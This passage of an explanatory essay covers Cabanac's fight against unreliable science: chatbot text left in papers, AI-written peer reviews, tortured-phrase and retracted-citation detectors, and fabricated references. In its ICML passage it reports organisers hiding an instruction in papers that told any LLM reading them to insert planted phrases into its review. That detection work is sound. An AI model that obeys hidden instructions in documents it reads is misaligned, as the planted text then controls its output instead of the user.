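Cabanac was as exasperated with the people who let "Regenerate response" into print as with those who pasted it. He asked on PubPeer how the words had survived "the coauthors, editors, referees, copy editors, and typesetters". He told Retraction Watch that even he, a computer scientist who did not help run these journals, had spotted the red flag. The publisher, Springer Nature, replied that it was investigating. The journal's editor-in-chief, Philippe Garrigues, had written to Cabanac saying that he had already acted on earlier warnings and that "this is not over".

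The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because Cabanac was looking for the phrase and they were not. They also have more to read than they used to. Fraisier-Vannier (2025), in *(Més)usages des LLM pour la production scientifique*, puts the world's output at 10,000 papers a day in 2015 and 17,500 in 2024. David Bimler, who also hunts fake papers, said in 2023 that the gatekeepers "can't keep up". But even an overworked reviewer should notice a button label in the middle of a methods section.

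In *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de Fake Science*, slides for a CNRS open science day, Cabanac (2023) advised reviewers to report tortured phrases. To detect text written by ChatGPT, he recommended looking for abrupt changes of style and references that don't exist.

In another case from the same slides, the publisher MDPI had printed a reviewer's report alongside an article, and the report contained the chatbot text "Regenerate Response". In *Bad smells in reviewers' reports*, Hubert, Cabanac and Labbé (2024) then set out to search MDPI's published reviews for signs of "review mills". María de los Ángeles Oviedo-García had found 85 very similar reports in 23 of MDPI's journals. Reviewers had pasted a standard text whatever the manuscript was about, which doesn't require AI. Outsiders can seldom check for such reviews because most journals keep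 them confidential.

Better figures are available for machine-learning conferences. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, examined the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and estimated that 21% were AI-generated (Emi, 2025). *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) adds that more than half of the reviews showed some AI involvement, and calls the analysis independent. It was independent of the conference, but Pangram has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells its detector.

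Another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried two policies in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using LLMs and let others use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. The second policy is close to the line that Cabanac draws for authors. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed participants anonymously afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. They found that 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted at least one forbidden use. The true rates may be higher, since the survey was voluntary and left out reviewers the organisers had already caught.

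The organisers had caught them by hiding an instruction in each paper under the ban, telling any LLM that read the file to put two particular phrases into the review. They drew the phrases at random from about 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. This method flagged about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offenders. Like the fingerprints that chatbots leave by accident, the planted phrases caught only people who pasted the text without reading it.

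Bans do have some effect. Pangram's detector classed 52% of a sample of reviews as human-written where the ban applied, against 37% where it didn't. At the AACR, the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 after the association banned AI from peer review in late 2023, and then began to climb again. (Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but on their own counts it is about a quarter.)

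### The publishers

The 2023 slides also list publishers among those responsible for polluting the literature, for failing to monitor ("ne monitorant pas"). Cabanac was blunter in Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026), where he said that publishers should be accountable for what they publish and should keep reassessing it. He found it "infuriating" that no publisher he knew of had a task force to check the bibliographies of the works it sells.

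His complaint is about what publishers do after publication, and he acknowledges that they do more before it. He noted in his slides that the industry had begun to treat tortured phrases as a warning sign. In The Conversation, he and his co-authors wrote that several publishers use his screener, some of them to stop suspect papers before they appear. Conferences and repositories have also become stricter. The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, ran Pangram's detector on the 969 position papers submitted in 2026 and found signs of AI throughout the text of 28.2% of them. The preprint repository arXiv now bans scientists for a year if their work contains invented references or other obvious AI content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026).

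The publishing side is more relaxed. In *The Latest Crisis*, the Scholarly Kitchen post that counted stock chatbot phrases, Crotty (2024) thought that existing systems were working "pretty well overall", but that journals should repeat automated checks at several stages instead of running them only on submission. This is sensible advice and would have caught "Regenerate response", but it doesn't address Cabanac's complaint, because the checks all come before publication. Publishers do sometimes recheck references after publication. Fraisier-Vannier cites one paper, which Cabanac had publicised on X, where the publisher PLOS could not confirm that 18 of the 76 references existed. This single case falls far short of the routine monitoring Cabanac wants.

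Publishers also have a financial reason to go slowly. Many journals charge authors a fee for each article, and the CNRS's spending on these fees rose from 1.8 million euros in 2017 to more than 3 million in 2020. A journal that depends on such fees earns nothing from rejecting a paper or rechecking an old one, and rechecking also costs money.

### Publish or perish

Cabanac's list of culprits ends with public authorities that promote "publish or perish", the pressure on researchers to keep publishing or lose their careers. In his 2025 talk he called counting articles and citations a limited and even harmful way to judge scientists. On this view, ChatGPT is a new way to meet an existing demand, and the history of the paper mills supports this view.

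The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad goes further in a short post that mentions Cabanac, *Workman, blame not thy tools!*. Harnad writes that far more papers are written than read, and that "They are just being counted." The two agree about the counting, but Harnad's point is hard to reconcile with Cabanac's picture of science as a wall that bad bricks can bring down, because nobody builds on a fake paper that nobody reads. Cabanac partly answers this in his talk, where he says that both humans and AIs will read the papers that publishers leave online. An AI that searches or summarises the literature can pass on claims from a paper that no scientist would have opened.

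The CNRS has tried to reduce the pressure. Since 2019 its researchers have assessed themselves by dividing forty points among several kinds of work, including publications, science communication and managing research, and explaining their choices. Cabanac observes that since the reform, the annual output of papers has kept growing in most countries but not in France. He acknowledges that this could mean France is falling behind, but prefers to see it as resistance to a "frenzy of low-impact scientific publications".

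The flat output fits either reading. The reform applies only to CNRS researchers, but the figures cover the whole country, including university professors like Cabanac. Funding or hiring could also have held the numbers down. A better test would be whether CNRS researchers now publish less than comparable colleagues in French universities, and whether other scientists use what they publish more.

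Lucienne Letellier, who works on scientific integrity at the CNRS, doubts that one country can do much while the pressure continues elsewhere. Cabanac's figures support her. Authors affiliated with India wrote 68% of the problematic papers from 2021 in his slides, and authors affiliated with China wrote 9%. A French reform changes nothing for them. The CNRS has joined an international coalition of more than 970 organisations to reform research assessment, but three-quarters of them are in Europe.

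## How does he propose to find and remove unreliable papers?

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov have run the Problematic Paper Screener since February 2021. Publishers may not recheck their bibliographies, but Cabanac told Times Higher Education that he had "done the work for them" with the screener. It now has ten detectors. The best known searches for odd wording, but Cabanac expects more from a newer one that searches for unreliable references.

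### From an odd phrase to a retraction

The wording detector relies on a list of tortured phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* and *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) describe most of the process.

1. A reader notices an odd phrase and sends it in. The administrators add it to the list if it seldom occurs in honest papers. The list had 276 phrases in October 2021 and more than 7,000 by May 2025.
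2. The screener searches the Dimensions database, which holds about 130 million papers, for everything on the list. Some searches allow a gap between the words. To find mangled versions of "128 bits", for example, it looks for "128" and "pieces" within five words of each other.
3. It lists the papers that match. A single match can be an accident, since a study of a 128-piece jigsaw would also match, so Cabanac's published counts include only papers with several phrases. He used a minimum of two in 2022 and has more recently used five.
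4. Somebody reads the paper and judges whether it is problematic or genuine.
5. If nobody has yet commented on the paper on PubPeer, the reader posts the evidence there.
6. Cabanac and his colleagues press the journal to retract it.

Reading the suspect papers takes the most time. In *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2022) reported that users had judged 744 of the 2,088 papers then listed to be problematic and had yet to assess the other 1,344. The number of papers with at least five tortured phrases grew from nearly 19,000 in January 2025 to about 25,000 in February 2026. Each phrase added to the screener's list can also catch old papers, so this growth doesn't prove that plagiarists have become more active.

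Clausse and colleagues found that publishers had retracted only about 16% of these papers by early 2025 (2,900 of more than 18,000). According to the minutes of Cabanac's talk to the Faculté de Santé, Université de Toulouse, in May 2025, his reports had led to more than 3,500 retractions. But that January, he and Labbé had written in The Conversation that the screener had been instrumental in more than 1,000 retractions. The number is unlikely to have more than tripled in four months, so the larger figure may include flagged papers that publishers would have retracted anyway.

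Even obvious nonsense can stay in print for years. In his 2023 slides, Cabanac showed a paper made with Mathgen, a program that generates meaningless mathematics. Someone reported it in March 2021, and the journal retracted it in August 2023. Lonni Besançon, a visualization researcher at Linköping University in Sweden, found 6,583 papers published by IEEE listed on the screener for tortured phrases. Besançon (2025) writes in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* that he reported a few hundred of them on PubPeer, and that most were still in print.

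### How often is the wording detector wrong?

Hautemulle reported an accuracy of at least 98% for papers with two or more tortured phrases. That figure dates from 2022, when the list was much shorter, and it doesn't measure how many bad papers the search missed.

A 2025 test gives some idea of what tortured-phrase screening misses. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues tried a version of the detector that uses regular expressions, patterns that each match many similar strings of text. Publishers can run it on manuscripts without subscribing to Dimensions. The team used it to search the main text of articles Hindawi published between 2020 and 2022, but not the figures, tables or references.

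The new version flagged 2,455 articles. Together, the two methods flagged 3,371 articles, and both flagged 1,948 of these (58%). By subtraction, the new version flagged 507 articles that the screener had not, and did not flag 916 that the screener had.

The team then checked the top 200 results. In 100 of them, both methods had found listed phrases in the same article. Another 48 were false positives, which the team attributed to the way the database indexes special characters and figures, and to faults in the screener's queries. The remaining 52 were misses, caused by flaws in the phrase list and by the new version skipping parts of the articles. These results aren't directly comparable with the 98% figure, because they measure whether two programs find the same words, not whether a paper is plagiarised. The top 200 are also not a random sample, so the 48 false positives don't show that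 a quarter of all flags are wrong.

The method works best in fields with fixed terminology. In the social sciences, Clausse, Badalova and colleagues looked for abbreviations that don't match the words beside them, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". They searched a German repository of 87,233 documents and found apparent mismatches in 9,322. They had checked 5,048 of these by the time they published, and only five looked problematic. Most were false alarms, such as "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", which is an English translation beside a French abbreviation.

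Besançon expects the screener to flag his essay, which would likely be a false alarm, because he quotes "flag to clamor", "herbal language processing" and many other tortured phrases in order to explain them. A human reader would see at once that he is quoting. The same is true of Cabanac's own papers on the subject, which is one reason the fourth step can't be left to the software.

Readers can't check papers that the search doesn't find, such as those in which an LLM has used the correct terms. Besançon got an LLM to produce "visual analytics inquiry" and similar odd phrases, but only by asking it to replace every word of his abstract with a synonym.

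### The wall of knowledge

Investigators can check a paper's references however well it is written. Cabanac explains why references matter by comparing knowledge to a wall in which each finding is a brick. If a brick is bad, he told the CNRS, "the whole wall potentially becomes fragile". He therefore wants journals to reassess papers that cite a retracted one and, where necessary, retract those too. He called this "chain retraction" in a 2024 comment in *Nature*.

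The minutes of his 2025 talk include an example unrelated to AI or paper mills. "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 economics paper, contained errors that undermined its conclusions. Politicians around the world had used it to justify austerity, and the correction came years later, too late to undo their decisions.

Cabanac's Feet of Clay tool, named after the biblical statue, finds papers that rely on questionable work. It lists every paper citing at least one work that a publisher has retracted, removed or withdrawn, that carries an expression of concern, or that another part of the screener has flagged. It had found 764,000 papers citing retracted work by January 2025, and its total reached 1.12 million in February 2026.

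The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector* page describes the 764,000 papers in one place as ones that "may be unreliable" and in another as "likely to be unreliable". The first description is fairer, because only about 5,000 of them, or 0.7%, cited five or more retracted works. The rest cited between one and four, and a single retracted reference might support the main result or just a passing remark in the introduction.

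Pesquisa FAPESP's *Beware* describes a much worse case, a 2023 conference paper by two computer engineers in India in which 18 of the 30 references had been retracted. Without those 18 and the statements that depended on them, little might remain of the case for doing the study. Cabanac told *Nature* that he was "not accusing anybody" and was only observing that such a paper may be unreliable.

A 2012 paper by the engineer Ali Nazari was at the top of his Feet of Clay list, with 33 of its 51 references retracted. Nazari had written 32 of the 33 himself, and an Australian university dismissed him in 2019 after accusations of misconduct. That bibliography is a reason to distrust the author as well as the sources. An honest scientist who cited one of the same 32 papers would also be on the list, but with much less reason for distrust.

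The clearest retraction on these grounds so far is of a book chapter on lung cancer. Springer Nature published it in November 2025 and retracted it two months later because it cited 64 studies that were either retracted or under an expression of concern. According to the notice, the statements based on those references were unreliable, and the editors said they had lost confidence in the whole chapter. The authors, who are based in Iran, disagreed. With so many doubtful sources, the editors had good reason to retract the chapter without working out which conclusions still held, but few of the other 1.12 million papers are as clear-cut.

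### Does a retracted reference spoil the paper?

A reader of the Times Higher Education article objected that retraction "must depend on the use of the cited work". If a chemist measures the melting point of a new compound and mentions a retracted paper in the introduction, the retraction does not make the measurement any less reliable.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, takes much the same position. It says in its guidelines that articles that based their conclusions on retracted work, such as systematic reviews, may themselves need correction or retraction. In one case, an editor had noticed a retracted reference in a manuscript, and COPE suggested asking the reviewers whether it supported the crux of the paper or whether the authors could delete or replace it.

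Cabanac's reported reply deals mainly with blame. Authors tell him that they cited the work in good faith, and many fear the stigma of a retraction. He answers that papers are retracted every day, which "doesn't mean the knowledge was wrong when it was cited", and that a reliable literature matters more than personal pride. This is a fair answer to an author worried about reputation, but it doesn't address the chemist's objection that the result never depended on the reference. Cabanac also talks of reassessing papers before any retraction, which would allow for that objection. His remark that "every knowledge brick" must be as robust as possible is harder to reconcile with it, because it treats all references as equally important.

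His case is strongest for meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Anyone with the data can remove a retracted trial and recalculate the estimate, as Cabanac asked for in his 2025 talk. Xu and colleagues have done this for clinical trials, according to *Beyond retractions*, an article from the BMJ Group. Removing the retracted trials changed the statistical significance of 16% of the meta-analyses and reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4%. Those numbers are alarming in medicine, and 157 clinical guidelines had cited the distorted reviews. But the significance did not change in the other 84%. These results support checking every affected meta-analysis and count against retracting them all automatically.

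Feet of Clay also doesn't detect why an author cited a paper. COPE's *Post-retraction citation* describes a *Science* analysis of 200 citations to two retracted COVID-19 papers. More than half did not mention the retraction. The others did, and an author who warns readers about a retracted paper helps correct the scientific record.

### References to works that don't exist

An LLM asked for sources can invent a plausible title and attach the names of real researchers to it. BibCheck, a free tool from the CNRS's information institute, looks for such inventions as well as for retracted papers. It is meant for authors who want to check a bibliography before they submit. In *Extraire de l'information dans la littérature scientifique avec TDM Factory*, Anki and Gaillard (2025) explain that it looks each reference up in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, checks it against Cabanac's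 screener, and returns one of four verdicts:

- **found**: Crossref has the work, and it is valid;
- **retracted**: Crossref has the work, but the screener lists it as retracted;
- **not found**: Crossref doesn't have it, but the reference does not look AI-generated;
- **to be verified**: Crossref doesn't have it, and the reference does look AI-generated.

The first two verdicts rest on public records. Choosing between the last two requires a guess about style, which checking references was supposed to avoid.

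Episciences, a French platform that hosts journals, now checks the references of new submissions against the screener too, and updates them if a publisher later retracts a cited work. This is close to the monitoring Cabanac wants from publishers. Magron (2026), in *Episciences Adopts Problematic Paper Screener as a Tool for Verifying Bibliographic References*, reports that a first check of nearly 170,000 references from older manuscripts found 226 that the screener lists, about one in 750. Most were Feet of Clay papers, which cite unreliable work, so the manuscripts citing them were two citations away from that work.

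Fabricated references are also rare, but they are increasing quickly. A widely reported twelvefold rise in fabricated references in medical papers comes from a May 2026 research letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. They compared 97.1 million references from 2.5 million papers in the open-access archive PubMed Central with the records behind the references' identifiers. When a reference did not match its record, they searched four databases for its title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

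They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The share of papers affected rose less steeply. In 2023 one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, and two years later one in 458 did. For early 2026, up to the seventh week, the figure was one in 277. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake, and all 18 suited the topic and named real urologists. The team did not show that an LLM had invented each reference. Paper mills and deliberate fraud could also produce them, though the rise began when papers written with chatbots would first have reached the archive.

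*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) arrives at a much higher figure by another route. Some references failed to match any database even before LLMs, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The study treats that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counts only the excess:

estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before LLMs

By this method, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) puts the 2025 rate at 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository used mostly by social scientists and lawyers. The *Lancet* team's rate for PubMed Central at the end of 2025 works out at roughly 0.01% of references, since the papers had about 50 each. Both studies show a steep rise, but their rates for PubMed Central differ more than twentyfold. The *Lancet* team's count is almost certainly too low, because the team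 could check only references with an identifier and confirmed them one at a time. Badalova and Mayr's estimate could be too high, because it includes titles that go unmatched for any new reason.

Fabricated references also appear in conference papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of such references at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

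### How certain is a reference check?

Accusing an author of inventing a reference is much fairer than accusing one on the basis of a style detector, provided that a person has looked for the cited work first. An honest author can refute the accusation about the reference by producing the work, but has no way to refute the probability that a style detector gives.

Software alone makes many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers, not including BibCheck, on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found that 33 were fabricated or otherwise faulty and 71 were sound.

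| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tool that was best at catching faulty references also flagged half of the sound ones. The test covered only three documents, but the causes of these errors are general: software misreads PDF files, and databases have gaps. Similarly, only 30 of the 464 candidates in the computing-education study were confirmed as fabrications. An editor who rejected papers based on the software alone would turn away many honest authors.

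Even a perfect reference check would pass a paper with invented data and real references. Retraction Watch reported on an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author said the list had been submitted in error and supplied a second, which also included nonexistent works, and then a third with real ones. BibCheck could have passed the third list, but it could not have shown whether the author had used those works to write the article. Similarly, Feet of Clay can't warn anyone about a fraudulent paper that no publisher has retracted and no detector has flagged.

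### Are retractions the damage or the repair?

Cabanac told the CNRS that he looks for gaps in the wall, "by which I mean retractions". Read literally, the metaphor makes each retraction a new hole. In *Does the glut of retractions mean science is in crisis?*, McIntosh, Aquarius and Bishop (2025) see retractions as a necessary course correction after bad actors got into the literature. They write that people accuse investigators like them of weakening trust in science, but that the blame belongs to those who contaminated it.

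They are right that the paper was already bad before anyone retracted it, and the notice lets other scientists avoid it. Cabanac used a better version of his own image in Toulouse, where the bad paper was the hole and the correction was masonry around it. That version doesn't conflict with the view of the three, two of whom have written with him about paper mills. Their point also means that a rising number of retractions can't show by itself whether science is getting worse, since more fraud and better detection would both increase it.

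Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references when the *Lancet* team finished its audit. Other papers were already citing some of the nonexistent works, and a few had reached systematic reviews that inform patient care.
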